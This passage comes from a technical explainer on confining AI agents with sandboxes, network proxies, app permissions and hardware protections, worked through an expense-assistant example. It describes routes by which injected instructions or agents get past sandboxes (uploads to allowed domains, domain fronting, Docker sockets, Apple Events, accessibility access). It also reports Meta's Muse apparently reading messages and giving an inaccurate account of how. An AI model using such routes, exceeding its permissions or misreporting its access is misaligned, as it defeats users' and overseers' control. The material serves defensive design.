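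Reading is much less restricted. According to Anthropic's documentation, a sandboxed command can by default read almost the whole computer, including files that hold passwords and keys. To limit reading to the project as well, a user has to turn on a separate setting.

For the network, the sandbox makes up for the kernel's ignorance of site names with a proxy, a program outside the sandbox that relays connections:

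1. On Linux, the command starts in a network namespace with no outside connection. On macOS, Seatbelt by default blocks every connection except the one to the proxy.
2. The command asks the proxy for a site by name.
3. The proxy compares the name with the lists of allowed and denied domains. The allowed list starts empty, and in the ordinary interactive mode a new name prompts the user.
4. The proxy looks up the address and refuses an allowed name that leads only to the computer itself or to certain other local addresses, such as the one from which cloud machines fetch their credentials.
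5. If the request passes, the proxy makes the connection and relays the traffic.

A program that ignores the proxy has no other route to the network, so its connections fail rather than bypass the list. The file and network limits depend on each other. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) argues that an agent with unrestricted network access could send out the user's login keys, and that an agent able to alter any file could tamper with the system until it gained network access.

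Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, similarly limits what it can do outside the project. According to *MXC Internals* (Holmwood, 2026), Codex used Seatbelt on macOS and a combination of Landlock and seccomp on Linux. Landlock can prevent writes outside the project, and seccomp can block the system calls that open network connections. Anthropic's Claude Cowork instead ran the whole agent in a Linux virtual machine on the user's computer and allowed network connections only to listed destinations.

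The clearest measured benefit of sandboxing is fewer interruptions. Anthropic reported that sandboxing reduced permission prompts by 84% in its internal use, and users who see fewer prompts might be more likely to read them. However, the company did not report how many users or sessions the figure covers, and the figure does not measure how many harmful commands the sandbox stopped.

In Zhong and colleagues' collection, 207 reports had confirmed harm or a demonstrated attack, and 42% of these involved system files, personal files or secrets outside the project. A strict boundary around the project could have stopped much of that, but it doesn't protect the project itself, where the agent needs to write.

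### The expense assistant's policy

The assistant can have a tighter policy than a coding agent because its task is predictable. In plain words, the operating system and the proxy should enforce these lines:

| | Resource | Rule | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | The assistant's program and libraries | read and run | it can't start without them |
| 2 | Receipts folder | read | originals should stay unchanged |
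| 3 | A folder containing only October's spreadsheet | read and write | many programs save by creating a new file and swapping it for the old one |
| 4 | A private temporary folder | read and write | downloaded receipts |
| 5 | This policy and the assistant's settings | no writing | the assistant can't widen its own access |
| 6 | Every other file | no access | covers contracts and saved passwords without naming them |
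| 7 | Other programs | no starting | the task needs none |
| 8 | Direct network connections | local proxy only | everything passes the list of sites |
| 9 | Proxy: the model's provider, the mail service, the claims system, listed hotels and airlines | allow | the sites the task uses |
| 10 | Proxy: every other site | refuse without asking | a new site needs a change to the policy |

Line 6 applies fail-safe defaults and does most of the work.

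The assistant's mail, web and claims tools have to enforce several limits in the permission table because the operating system can't. Once the proxy admits the mail service, the operating system can't distinguish October's hotel receipts from the other 40,000 messages. It also can't tell a draft claim from a submitted one, or £140 from £1,400. Web traffic is usually encrypted, so a proxy that doesn't decrypt it can read the hotel's name but not the exact link.

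### Failures and their signs

A sandbox that fails to start can look like one that works. Claude Code's sandbox is off by default. If a user turns it on but a required component is missing, Claude Code runs commands without the sandbox unless another setting makes the program exit. Landlock can fail partially, because older kernels support fewer of its rules and many programs apply only the supported ones. A company that replaces Claude Code's proxy with its own can also lose protection, because Claude Code's domain lists no longer apply to traffic through the new proxy.

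Nothing visibly goes wrong in any of these cases, so the way to detect them is to check whether a forbidden action succeeds. Anthropic recommends asking the agent to try one, such as creating a file in the home directory. Commands that the user types into Claude Code herself usually run outside the sandbox, so typing the command is not a reliable test. The expense assistant could be tested after every update by asking it to open a harmless file in the contracts folder and a page on an unlisted site. These tests should use the assistant's own tools, since it has no command line.

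An allowed domain may also accept uploads. A coding agent often needs to download from github.com, but anyone with an account can store files there, so an injected instruction could make the agent send private code to an attacker's repository while contacting only allowed domains. The proxy also relies on the domain name that the program supplies. On some shared hosting, a program can give the proxy an allowed name and then request a different site inside the encrypted connection, which is called domain fronting. Proxy logs may show an unusually large upload to a site that the agent should mostly download from, but a stolen password is too short to stand out.

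A proxy that decrypts traffic can check more, but it also has access to everything the agent sends. A proxy built for one purpose can be even stricter. Anthropic's 2025 article describes the web version of Claude Code, where a dedicated proxy handles the agent's exchanges with GitHub. Among other checks, it verifies that the agent sends code only to the branch configured for that session.

Child processes normally inherit the sandbox, but a confined program may be able to act outside it through an unconfined one. Access to Docker's control socket gives nearly full access to the machine, because the Docker service will start a container with any folder mounted in it. On macOS, a setting that permits Apple Events, the messages applications use to control one another, lets a sandboxed command launch other applications outside the sandbox. Under WSL, a Linux command can have Windows run a Windows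 program, and Claude Code can block this only if an optional seccomp filter is installed. In each case, the unconfined program is a confused deputy in Hardy's sense. A process list reveals the problem when it shows a new program whose parent is a system service instead of the agent.

A sandbox may not cover every part of an agent. Claude Code's shell sandbox does not cover its built-in file and web tools, local MCP servers or hooks (commands that run automatically at set moments). A sandbox rule that stops shell commands from reading a file does not stop the built-in reading tool, which follows separate permission rules. In the misuse reports, the problem was usually the reverse, with shell commands bypassing rules on the built-in tools. Running the entire agent in a container or virtual machine puts the built-in tools and shell commands behind one boundary.

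Finally, people switch off a sandbox that gets in their way. In 41 of the 290 reports that Zhong and colleagues studied, the sandbox fitted the work badly, for example by blocking tests, builds or the graphics processor, or by leaving exposed files unprotected. Of the six coding agents they compared, Codex and Cursor had a sandbox on by default but offered to rerun a failed command without it. Claude Code, Gemini CLI and VS Code Copilot had one that the user had to turn on, and OpenCode had none. Repeated offers to run commands outside the sandbox led some users to disable it. In Claude Code, a standing rule that approves a command also approves its rerun outside the sandbox, so the user may see no prompt. A growing list of exempt commands is an early sign of trouble. Allowing access to the one folder or site that a tool needs is usually safer than exempting the tool.

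MXC has two modes that help identify those needs. According to Clubic, learning mode blocks unauthorised operations and records them, while permissive mode records them but lets them through. If an administrator forgets to turn off permissive mode, unauthorised operations will continue to be allowed.

Zhong and colleagues propose a more flexible boundary, a Linux filesystem called YoloFS that sits between the agent and the real files. It holds the agent's changes aside until the user accepts them, and takes a snapshot after each command so that the agent can inspect and undo the effects. When a command tries to open a sensitive file that no rule covers, such as a login key, YoloFS pauses the request and asks the user about that file. Agents noticed and reversed the damage in 8 of 11 test tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other 3, the changes looked like part of the job, but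 the user could still reject them. On 112 routine tasks, agents succeeded 99% of the time, as often as without YoloFS, and with fewer interruptions. The designers ran these tests themselves. Holding changes aside also helps only with files, and a snapshot can't recover a secret that a command has already sent over the network.

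## Restricting cameras, microphones, screens and personal data

File and network rules don't cover what an agent could learn through the camera and microphone of a laptop or phone, or from what other programs show on the screen. Phones, and later desktop computers, added a second set of permissions for these and for personal data such as contacts, photos and location. The user allows or denies each permission, usually one app at a time.

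### What happens when an app uses the camera

The expense assistant's permission table turns the camera off. But suppose the employee has a paper taxi receipt and opens an expenses app on her phone to photograph it:

1. The app's developer has declared the need in advance. An Android app lists the camera permission in its manifest, a file that comes with the app. An iOS or macOS app carries a sentence explaining why it uses the camera, and iOS closes an app that tries to use the camera without one.
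2. The employee presses the app's camera button, and the app asks the operating system for permission. The system draws the prompt, so the app can't alter the choices. On Apple's systems the prompt includes the developer's sentence, which may not be true.
3. The system stores her answer together with the app's identity. It doesn't ask again unless she allowed only a single use.
4. The app has no direct access to the camera hardware. It requests images from a system service, which checks the stored answer when the app starts the camera.
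5. While the camera is on, a coloured dot appears at the top of the phone's screen. Mac laptops have a light beside the camera instead.
6. She can withdraw the permission in the settings. The app's next attempt to use the camera fails, but the app keeps any photographs it has already taken.

Apple's consent system for the Mac, Transparency, Consent and Control (TCC), stores users' answers to permission requests in a database. According to wts.dev's *Can You Really Trust That Permission Pop-Up On macOS?*, each row names an app, a service such as the camera, and the user's answer. This is close to Lampson's access matrix, with apps as the subjects. When one app asks to send commands to another, a fourth column names the receiving app, so permission to control Mail doesn't extend to Terminal. The prompt and the database record must also name the same requesting app. Until Apple fixed a flaw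 with macOS 15.5 in May 2025, a malicious app could make macOS show a prompt in one app's name and apply the user's answer to another.

macOS writes many of these checks to its log. The Eclectic Light Company's *Privacy* (2026) used the log to follow a test app's request to list the Documents folder and open a file there. Such a record can help later if a user and a developer disagree about what an agent read.

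### From lists at installation to narrower permissions

Early versions of Android listed an app's permissions at installation. Users had to accept the whole list or do without the app, before seeing how it used any of them. In 2015, Android 6.0 moved requests for sensitive permissions to run time, so users decided when an app first needed the camera or contacts. iOS already worked this way for location and some other data.

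Later versions of iOS and Android let users grant narrower permissions. iOS 13 (2019) and Android 11 (2020) let users allow access to their location for a single use, and Android 11 offered the same option for the camera and microphone. iOS 14 (2020) and Android 12 (2021) let users share an approximate location instead of a precise one, which is enough for an app that only needs to know the user's city. iOS 14 also let users share selected photos instead of the whole library. Android 11 began withdrawing permissions from apps that the user had not opened for months.

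A single-use permission works for photographing one receipt, but less well for an agent that runs in the background for an hour, because on Android the permission expires soon after the user leaves the app. The agent would then have to stop and ask again, and users may not read prompts that appear often.

Employers have a reason to return to lists of permissions. Apple's deployment guide for iOS 27 and macOS 27 describes a combined prompt in which an organisation sets an app's default permissions and gives a justification. If the employee selects "Allow", the defaults apply and she sees no further prompts. If she selects "Not Now", the usual separate prompts appear. The combined prompt saves her time, but she again has to judge several permissions before using the app.

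### When choosing an item grants the permission

A prompt often asks about a whole category, such as all of someone's photos, when she only wants to share one. In *User-Driven Access Control* (2012), Roesner, Kohno and colleagues proposed that the system should treat the action the user is taking anyway as the permission. With a camera, this works as follows:

1. The developer puts a camera button in the app, but the operating system supplies the button and draws it.
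2. The system prevents the app from changing the button's appearance or covering it with something misleading.
3. The user presses the button, and the system checks that the press came from her and not from software.
4. The app gets the camera for that use, without a prompt.

The researchers called such buttons access control gadgets. They applied the same idea to copying and pasting, dragging and dropping, and choosing content from another app.

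The photo pickers in iOS and Android follow this principle. The system's picker displays the library, and the app receives only the pictures the user selects. Like a capability, the selection both identifies a picture and gives the app the right to read it.

The scheme suits a person better than an agent because it relies on a person making the click. An agent that picks a photo for the user generates the click in software. If the system rejects such clicks, the agent can't use the picker. If it accepts them, a click no longer shows what the user wants, and an instruction hidden in the hotel's message could produce one. The user could pick the photos herself, but selecting 30 receipts one by one is much of the work she wanted to hand over.

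Some choices are still worth leaving to the employee. She can select the receipts folder once, in the system's own file dialog, and give the assistant access to only that folder. This works because she knows which folder it needs. She can't select the 25 relevant messages in advance, because finding them is part of the assistant's job.

### Permissions that cross many apps

Prompts and pickers are designed for apps that mostly work with their own data and sometimes need something else. An agent that uses a computer the way a person does must see and control other apps. Three Mac permissions allow this, and each gives access to many apps at once.

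Screen recording permission lets an app capture what other apps display. In 2024, Apple tested a new reminder warning users that an app with this permission might "collect information from any open applications on your desktop", as 9to5Mac reported in *macOS Sequoia adds weekly permission prompt for screenshot and screen recording apps* (2024). An agent with screen recording can therefore read the visible page of a client contract that the employee has open in her word processor, even though the sandbox blocks the contracts folder. MacRumors' *Apple Tweaks Screen Recording App Permissions to Decrease Popup Frequency* (2024) describes how Apple cut the reminders from weekly during testing to monthly at release, then reduced them further in the next update for apps that people used regularly.

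Accessibility access exists for assistive software such as screen readers. It lets a program read the text and controls in other apps and operate them with clicks and keystrokes. An agent with this access can have the word processor open a contract, and the operating system receives the request from the word processor, which is allowed to open it. The word processor then acts as a confused deputy. On Android, malicious apps have used accessibility access to gain other permissions by pressing "Allow" on the prompts.

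Full Disk Access lets an app read almost every file on the Mac, including the stored data of Mail, Messages and Safari. According to Shivam's *AI agents take over PCs built for humans, forcing operating system rethink* (2026), Apple cites backup software as one reason for this access, and an app can't turn it on itself because the user must do so in System Settings. Unlike a backup program, which copies files, an agent interprets what it reads and may act on it.

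A note collected in *Golden Gate Application Support Protection* reports that in macOS 27 (Golden Gate), Apple moved the consent database so that an attacker with Full Disk Access can no longer edit the user's privacy settings. *macOS 27 Denies Cross-Team Container Access Without Asking* reports that when an app tries to read data belonging to another developer's app, macOS now refuses by default instead of asking the user. The refusal can look like a missing file to the program, so an agent might tell the user that the data doesn't exist, or look for it by another route.

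Under the per-app model, the operating system can also attribute a program's access request to the wrong app. macOS generally treats a command-line program as part of the terminal application that started it. A developer who gave Terminal Full Disk Access for a backup script has also given it to any coding agent she starts there, unless a sandbox restricts the agent.

### The dispute over Meta's Muse

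In September 2026 Jason Aten, a technology columnist for *Inc.*, reported that Meta's desktop agent, Muse, had accessed his private messages although he thought he had denied it permission. According to NDTV Profit's *Meta Pushes Back On Muse Privacy Claims, Says Message Access Requires Permissions*, he asked Muse how it had got the messages, and Muse replied that it was syncing his device's notifications.

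Meta disputes the claim. It says that Muse can read messages only if the user turns on both Full Disk Access and a separate Messages connector, and that Muse's explanation was inaccurate.

In *Muse privacy and trust*, Mac developer Reece (2026) describes trying to read the Messages database from his own app, which, like Muse, runs outside Apple's app sandbox. macOS blocked the app because it didn't have Full Disk Access. When he tried to reach the database by controlling Terminal, macOS prompted him for approval. His test supports Meta's point that macOS stops an app from quietly reading the database, but it can't establish which settings were on when Muse ran on Aten's Mac. The agent's explanation can't establish this either, since a language model can produce a plausible account of its access without having any record of it.

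### What Apple changed in macOS 27.3

Apple announced on 2 October 2026, without naming Muse, that it would add controls to Full Disk Access. Engadget's *Apple sounds the alarm on AI agents and 'Full Disk Access'* quotes Apple's warning that some developers were exposing files, mail, messages and browsing history "without users' full knowledge and understanding". Apple released the controls on 16 November in the second test version of macOS 27.3.

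In macOS 27.2, a single setting called Device Control and Data Access lets an app send email, edit contacts and photos, monitor the keyboard, record the screen and control any other app. *macOS 27.3 Bringing New Privacy and Full Disk Access Controls* (Hackett, 2026) relays a description of the two settings that replace it. "Accessibility" is for assistive technology. "System & App Protection Override" is for apps that bypass some of macOS's protections to control other apps or automate tasks, as many agents do. The user can choose which apps an agent with the override may reach, such as Mail but not Messages.

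Help Net Security's *Apple splits Mac app permissions fearing overreaching AI agents* describes two more controls. Users can require an app to ask each time it needs access, and an indicator shows when one app is controlling another through the override. Some early testers complained that they couldn't dismiss the indicator, even for window-management tools they had already approved. A permanent indicator is annoying for a tool that runs all day, and people may stop noticing it.

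Users can still grant an app Full Disk Access, but it is harder to do so without seeing the consequences. Engadget's *Apple adds new disk controls to prevent AI agents from running amok* describes a screen warning that the Mac "will not be able to protect your data" from the chosen app. The screen lists what the app could do, including deleting and exporting all the user's data and browsing the web as the user. macOS also encourages users to choose specific folders instead. For an agent that works with one folder, limiting access to that folder reduces the possible damage far more than the warning does, because the limit applies even if the user approves without reading.

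The changes leave several gaps:

- They apply only to new requests. Someone who gave an agent Full Disk Access in September keeps that arrangement until she changes it herself.
- Developers of backup and assistive apps can apply for an entitlement, a right that Apple attaches to a particular app, to keep the old behaviour in new installations. For now, Apple lets known apps of these kinds keep it without one.
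- Commands in Terminal could turn off the new warnings in the second beta, according to ifun.de's *macOS 27.3*, although this also reduced the extra controls. TecnoAndroid's *macOS 27.3 beta 3 pubblica* reports that the third beta removed some of these switches.

Apple has also changed how apps get onto the approval screen. IBTimes UK's *Apple's MacOS 27.3 May Tighten AI Access* explains that an app could previously get onto the Full Disk Access list, with its switch off, by trying and failing to read a protected file. The developer then only had to tell the user to turn the switch on. In the third beta, the user has to press a "+" button to see the apps that have recently asked for access. This adds a step, but developers can still easily tell users what to do.

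macOS 27.3 had not shipped by the start of December. MacRumors' *Third iOS 27.3 and macOS Golden Gate 27.3 Public Betas Now Available* (2026) reported a third public beta on 1 December, and IBTimes Australia's *Apple Tightens Mac Security in macOS 27.3 to Rein In AI Agents* expected the release that month, so the details may still change.

In macOS 27, companies that manage Macs centrally can no longer grant Accessibility access with the older kind of management profile, according to documentation an Apple engineer quotes in *PPPC Accessibility Profile Not Applied on Golden Gate Beta When Deployed*, a thread on Apple's developer forum. Administrators have to use Apple's newer management system instead, and an automation tool that depended on the old profile may stop working after an upgrade.

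### How Android and Windows handle agents that operate other apps

Android has several ways for one app to see or control another. An app that records the screen must get the user's consent for each session, and recent versions of Android let the user share a single app instead of the whole display. An app's accessibility service can usually read and operate other apps once the user turns it on in the settings. Developers can protect parts of their apps from both kinds of access. They can mark a window as secure, which keeps it out of screenshots, and since Android 14 they can hide sensitive controls from services that don't identify themselves as accessibility tools.

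Google also offers AppFunctions, a feature designed for agents and introduced with Android 16. According to Google's developer documentation, it lets an app publish particular operations that an authorised agent can call. To create a note, for example, the agent supplies a title and some text without looking at the notes app's screen. Google compares AppFunctions to MCP tools.

For apps that publish no such functions, Google announced in February 2026 that its Gemini assistant would operate a limited set of them on some phones through their ordinary screens. Gemini works in a separate virtual window without access to the rest of the device. The user can watch and take over, and Google says Gemini is designed to alert the user before a sensitive step such as a purchase. The system can enforce the window's limits, but the alert depends partly on the agent identifying the step as sensitive.

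Windows is less restrictive by default. An ordinary desktop program can generally capture the screen and send clicks and keystrokes to other programs in the same session without a prompt, unless the receiving programs run with higher privileges. Windows has camera and microphone switches for each app from Microsoft's store, but most traditional desktop programs share one switch.

Microsoft restricts agents mainly by running them outside the user's session. In the agent features it began previewing in late 2025, an agent works under its own account on its own desktop, called an agent workspace. An administrator has to turn the feature on. Microsoft's support documentation lists six personal folders that agents can request, including Documents, Downloads and Pictures, and the user can let a given agent use them always, only after asking each time, or never. The session containers in MXC use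 the same kind of separation. An agent on its own desktop can't see a contract open on the user's screen, but it can open the file directly if the contract is saved in Documents and the user has allowed access to that folder.

### Showing the agent less

Even when an agent needs to use another app, it seldom needs everything that app could show. Developers have three main ways to narrow its view:

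| Method | What it keeps from the agent | What the agent still sees | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| One window | other apps and, usually, notifications | everything in that window | tasks that move between apps |
| Masked fields | passwords, card numbers and other recognised items | whatever the masking software misses | the agent can't check a value it can't see |
| A structured interface to the app | anything the chosen function doesn't return | text inside the results | someone has to build the function |

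Sharing one window can work like Roesner's gadgets. On macOS, the user can select what to share in a private window picker, and an app that bypasses the picker triggers a warning. But a single window can still show more than the agent needs. The employee's mail window may show the hotel's receipt next to the subject line of a letter about her salary, and any visible message can contain an injected instruction.

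Masking hides private details within a window that the assistant can see. Software can reliably blank out a password field if the app marks it as one, but detecting which numbers in an ordinary email are private is less reliable. Masking too much can also prevent the assistant from completing its task. For example, if the software hides every long number on a receipt, the assistant may be unable to distinguish two bookings at the same hotel.

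A structured interface can hide the most data because the agent receives only the fields that a function returns. For the expense assistant, a mail function could return the sender, date and amount of each hotel receipt without showing the inbox, so the salary letter would never enter the model's context. A malicious sender could still put misleading text in one of those fields.

Agents can complete more tasks when they work without screen images. *OSWorld* (Xie et al., 2024) tested models on everyday computer tasks. GPT-4o completed about 5% of them from screenshots and about 11% from the accessibility tree, a text description of the controls on the screen. *Beyond Browsing* (Song, Xu et al., 2024) compared agents that browsed websites with agents that could call the sites' programming interfaces. An agent that could do both completed 38.9% of tasks, over 24 percentage points more than one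 that only browsed. An agent restricted to the programming interfaces also did better than the browsing agent.

Newer models handle screenshots much better than those did, so the gap may have closed or reversed. The two experiments also tested the format of the information more than its amount. An accessibility tree can include text that isn't visible on the screen, and a general programming interface may let an agent delete records that it couldn't delete through a web page, so a structured interface protects data only when its functions are narrow. Neither experiment measured how much masking data or limiting an agent to a single window reduces its performance.

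The employee selects the expense assistant's two folders in the system's file dialog and gives it no screen recording, accessibility access or Full Disk Access. It also shouldn't have the new macOS override for Mail, even if Messages stays blocked, because the override would give the assistant access to her whole mailbox and let it send mail, both of which her permission table rules out.

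## Restrictions built into hardware

Every software gate on the laptop depends on checks in the processor's circuits that limit which memory a program can read or write. Without them, a script could overwrite the kernel code that keeps it from opening the client contracts. It could also copy a contract from the memory of a word processor that already had it open.

### Privilege levels and memory protection

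A processor runs at one of several privilege levels. Ordinary programs run at the lowest level and the kernel runs at a higher one. Some instructions, including those that set which memory a program may use, work only at the higher levels. If an agent's script attempts one of these instructions, the processor refuses to execute it and hands control to the kernel, which usually ends the script.

A circuit called the memory-management unit (MMU) checks each program's use of memory. Every program has its own numbering of memory, which the MMU translates into physical locations in blocks called pages, often of 4,096 bytes. Suppose the expense assistant reads the byte at address 40,000:

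1. The MMU divides 40,000 by 4,096, which gives page 9 and a remainder of 3,136.
2. It looks up page 9 in a table that the kernel keeps for the assistant. The entry names a physical page, say number 700, and the rights the assistant has there.
3. If the entry allows reading, the MMU fetches byte 3,136 of physical page 700.
4. If the entry forbids reading, or there is no entry, the processor hands control to the kernel.

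The assistant's page table has no entry for the word processor's private memory, so the assistant cannot reach the open contract through any address. The MMU caches recent translations to save time, and the kernel must make it discard them when the table changes. Otherwise, the old access rights stay in effect.

Network cards, graphics processors and disk drives can read and write memory directly, bypassing the processor's MMU. A separate unit, the input–output memory-management unit (IOMMU), applies similar tables to these devices. The kernel can use it to let a network card write incoming data to one area of memory and nowhere else. Without an IOMMU, a malicious device could copy passwords from memory or overwrite the kernel. An IOMMU is also important when a company gives an agent's virtual machine direct use of a graphics processor, since code in the virtual machine could otherwise make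 that processor read the rest of the computer's memory. The IOMMU protects only whole pages, so a device may also be able to read unrelated data that shares a page with its own.

Both units enforce whatever the kernel writes in their tables. An attacker who takes over the kernel can rewrite the tables.

### From the CAP computer to CHERI

Pages are too large to separate pieces of data within one program. Suppose the expense assistant's software copies each receipt into an 800-byte space at addresses 40,000 to 40,799, and stores the £500 ceiling at address 40,800. Both are on page 9, where the program may write. If the copying code doesn't check a receipt's length, an attacker can send one that runs past the end of the space and changes the ceiling to £50,000, which the claims tool would then enforce. *CHERI under Fault Injection* (Schreyer, 2026) cites a Google estimate that memory-safety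 flaws, such as this one, make up about 75% of the vulnerabilities exploited in zero-day attacks, which use a flaw before a fix is available.

Capability hardware makes the processor check a token, called a capability, instead of a bare address. Researchers at the University of Cambridge built an early example, the CAP computer, which began operating in 1976. A process could use a segment of memory only if it held a capability for that segment. Each segment contained either data or capabilities, never both, so a program couldn't write a number as data and then use it as a capability.

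Such tokens can be hard to withdraw. In IBM's System/38, introduced in 1978, some pointers carried access rights and kept them even after the permissions on the object changed. IBM later dropped these pointers from a successor system because people had come to see them as a security liability.

The main modern design is Capability Hardware Enhanced RISC Instructions (CHERI), which adds capabilities to existing types of processor. According to Watson (2024), the University of Cambridge and the research institute SRI International began developing it in 2010. In a conventional program, a pointer is only a number that gives a location in memory. *μFork* (2025), a paper on an operating system that uses CHERI, explains that CHERI lengthens each pointer from 64 to 128 bits to make room for bounds and permissions, and adds a one-bit tag that the hardware stores separately. A pointer to the assistant's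 receipt space would contain:

| Part | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Address | 40,000 | where the pointer currently points |
| Base | 40,000 | the lowest byte it may access |
| Top | 40,800 | the first byte beyond its range |
| Permissions | read, write | the program can't run the receipt as code |
| Tag | 1 | the pointer is valid |

The draft specification from RISC-V International (2024), which maintains an open standard for processors, allows access to a byte at address $A$ only if

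$$\text{base} \le A < \text{top}.$$

The copying code can therefore write to byte 40,799 but not to byte 40,800, where the ceiling is stored. The processor checks every byte of a write, so an eight-byte write starting at 40,796 fails even though its first four bytes would fit. The oversized receipt now causes an error instead of raising the ceiling, although an attacker could still use it to crash the assistant.

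Software can narrow a CHERI pointer but can't widen it again. The assistant could give an image library a read-only pointer to bytes 40,100 to 40,199, and the library could not use that pointer to reach the rest of the receipt. Software also can't set the tag to 1 directly. If a program writes ordinary data over any part of a stored pointer, the hardware clears the tag, and the next attempt to use the pointer fails. An attacker therefore can't turn a number in a receipt into a working pointer.

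CHERI still depends on software to choose sensible bounds. If a programmer gives the copying code one pointer that covers both the receipt and the ceiling, the processor will allow the overwrite. Withdrawing access is also difficult, as it was on the System/38. The paper *PoisonCap* (2026) notes that programs can copy capabilities without registering them in any central table. When a program frees memory for reuse, old pointers to it may remain elsewhere. Software can use the tags to find pointers in memory and cancel the outdated ones. Schreyer points out that CHERI's guarantees cover only attacks through software, not deliberate physical faults.

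In an AI agent, CHERI would mainly protect the ordinary software around the model. Like other capability systems, it does not affect which instructions in its input the model follows.

### How far CHERI has reached

The employee's laptop almost certainly has no CHERI processor. The CHERI Alliance's *CHERI Adoption Global Ecosystem Assessment Q1 2026* (2026) found adoption concentrated in "evaluation, prototype, and early pilot stages", with hardware maturing more slowly than software. It listed a shortage of production chips and limited commercial demand among the barriers to adoption. The Alliance promotes CHERI, so it had little reason to understate progress.

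The most powerful CHERI hardware, Arm's Morello processor, is still a research prototype. It shipped on a development board in 2022 and has four cores running at 2.5 GHz. Earlier research versions ran at about 100 MHz on reprogrammable chips, according to CTSRD-CHERI's *Software ecosystem enablement*, and were too slow for large-scale tests of desktop applications and server software.

CHERI is closer to ordinary use in small embedded chips. In March 2026, CHERIoT's *ICENI on a development board* (2026) announced the first manufactured chip to use CHERIoT, a version of CHERI for small devices. The chip runs at up to 250 MHz. A co-founder of the company that makes it wrote the announcement. OpenTitan (2026), an open-source project whose security chip already ships in Chromebooks, plans to add optional CHERI support to the next version.

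A Linux computer needs a larger processor. In March, lowRISC (2026), a company that develops open chip designs, released a design for a CHERI system that can run Linux. The design runs in simulation or on a reprogrammable test board, and lowRISC was still looking for partners to manufacture it.

### Keys that an agent can use but never hold

A secure processor is a small processor, separate from the main one, that stores secret keys and uses them on request. Apple calls the one in its devices the Secure Enclave, and many Windows computers have a Trusted Platform Module for similar purposes. Suppose the company's claims system accepts a claim only with the employee's digital signature:

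1. During setup, the secure processor generates a private key $d$ and a matching public key $Q$. It releases only $Q$, which the claims system stores.
2. The assistant prepares a claim $m$, and its software computes a hash $h = H(m)$. This is a short string, often 32 bytes, that in practice changes whenever the claim changes.
3. The assistant asks the secure processor to sign $h$. The processor computes the signature $s = \mathrm{Sign}(d, h)$ internally and returns only $s$.
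4. The claims system recomputes $h$ from the claim it received and uses $Q$ to check that $s$ is a valid signature for it.

An injected instruction can't make the assistant reveal $d$, because neither the assistant nor the kernel ever has it. Once the employee stops the assistant, an attacker who controlled it can't use it to sign anything new. A stolen password, by contrast, could work from another computer until someone changed it.

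While the assistant is running, however, the attacker can make it request signatures for false claims. The secure processor protects the key but receives only the hash, so it can't distinguish a claim for £140 from one for £1,400. It therefore acts as a confused deputy, returning a valid signature for either.

The company could require the employee's fingerprint for each signature. Software can't supply the touch, so the attacker can no longer obtain signatures unnoticed. But the employee still relies on the amount shown on the laptop's screen, and malicious software could display £140 while sending the secure processor a payment of £1,400 to sign. Some payment devices avoid this by showing the amount on their own screen and having their own confirm button. Such a device must interpret the transaction, which makes it more complicated than one that signs any hash it receives.

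Secure processors can also protect the operating system's permission checks when a computer starts. Apple says the T2 security chip in later Intel-based Macs ensures that only trusted operating-system software loads. This stops an attacker from substituting a kernel that lacks these checks, but the genuine kernel may still contain flaws.

### Microphone disconnects and camera lights

The operating system's camera and microphone permissions are software checks, so someone who takes over the kernel can bypass them. A physical gate can still work in that case. Apple's *Hardware microphone disconnect* explains how closing the lid of a recent Mac laptop turns off its microphone:

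1. A sensor detects that the lid has closed, for example from the angle of the hinge.
2. The sensor sends a signal to a simple circuit that nobody can reprogram.
3. Within about half a second, the circuit cuts the microphone's data lines or a signal that the microphone needs to operate.

Apple designed the circuit to work even if an attacker controls the kernel or the firmware, the software stored in the laptop's components. Where a sensor needs calibration, Apple permanently locks the sensitive settings during production. It leaves the camera connected because the closed lid blocks its view. The circuit controls only the built-in microphone, so a headset or external webcam may still pick up sound when the laptop is shut.

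When the lid is open, the user has to rely on the camera light to tell whether the camera is on. In the safest design, the light and the image sensor share a power supply, so the sensor can't run with the light off. If firmware controls the light separately, someone who changes the firmware may be able to keep the light off while the camera is on.

According to AppleInsider's *Researchers find way to activate iSight cameras without alerting users*, Apple's older iSight cameras were supposed to have a "hardware interlock" between the sensor and the indicator light. Brocker and Checkoway (2014) showed in *iSeeYou* that the light on some older MacBooks and iMacs depended on firmware instead, and that software could record video while the light stayed off. Owners could not have discovered this through normal use, because the light came on as expected.

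Some laptops, including models from Framework and Purism, have kill switches that electrically disconnect the camera and microphone, preventing recording rather than just warning the user as a light does. A mute key often only makes the operating system ignore the microphone. A test recording shows whether either control is working at that moment, but to find out whether software could override it, someone has to examine the circuit or trust the manufacturer's description.

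The expense assistant needs neither device, and a kill switch would keep both off even if a software update changed the assistant's permissions. The employee would have to turn them back on for video calls, and the switch could not then block the assistant without also blocking the calling program.

### Independent limits on robots

Engineers can place similar limits on physical actions. When a learned model controls a robot arm, for instance, they can install a separate safety controller with its own sensors:

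1. The model sends a movement command to the arm's motion controller, which drives the motors.
2. The safety controller measures the arm's speed, position and force, and compares them with limits that an engineer has set.
3. If the arm exceeds a limit, the safety controller cuts power to the motors, and brakes hold the joints in place.

The protection works only if the model has no connection through which it could change those limits or restore the power. The safety controller may run software, but that software can be small enough to test thoroughly, as Anderson required of a reference monitor. Some limits need no software. A steel block can stop a robot arm from turning too far, and a weak motor can't exert much force whatever command it receives.

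A safety controller has to act before the arm reaches a person. If the arm moves at speed $v$, the controller takes time $t$ to react and the brakes slow the arm at a constant rate $a$, the stopping distance is

$$x = vt + \frac{v^2}{2a}.$$

A robot arm that reacts in 0.1 seconds and brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared stops within 3.75 centimetres when moving at 0.25 metres per second, but needs 30 centimetres at 1 metre per second. The engineer therefore has to set the speed and range limits together.

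The Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation therapy machine, showed the danger of replacing independent limits with software. Between 1985 and 1987 it gave at least six patients massive overdoses. Its manufacturer had relied on software for safety functions that the earlier Therac-20 also protected with hardware interlocks. The Therac-20 had a similar software fault, but its interlocks prevented overdoses.

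Cutting the power is not always safe, since a robot arm that stops suddenly may drop what it is carrying. An arm that stays within every hardware limit can still slowly pour the wrong chemical into a tank.

### What a circuit cannot judge

Hardware can enforce limits on speed, memory addresses and the position of a lid because a circuit can measure them, but no circuit can measure whether an action serves the user's task. If the hotel's message causes the expense assistant to add a false £90 taxi fare, the assistant writes the figure to its own memory, through a pointer whose bounds allow it. The secure processor then signs the claim correctly. To catch the false fare, a gate has to compare the claim's contents with the receipts.

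## Checking each tool call in the agent's software

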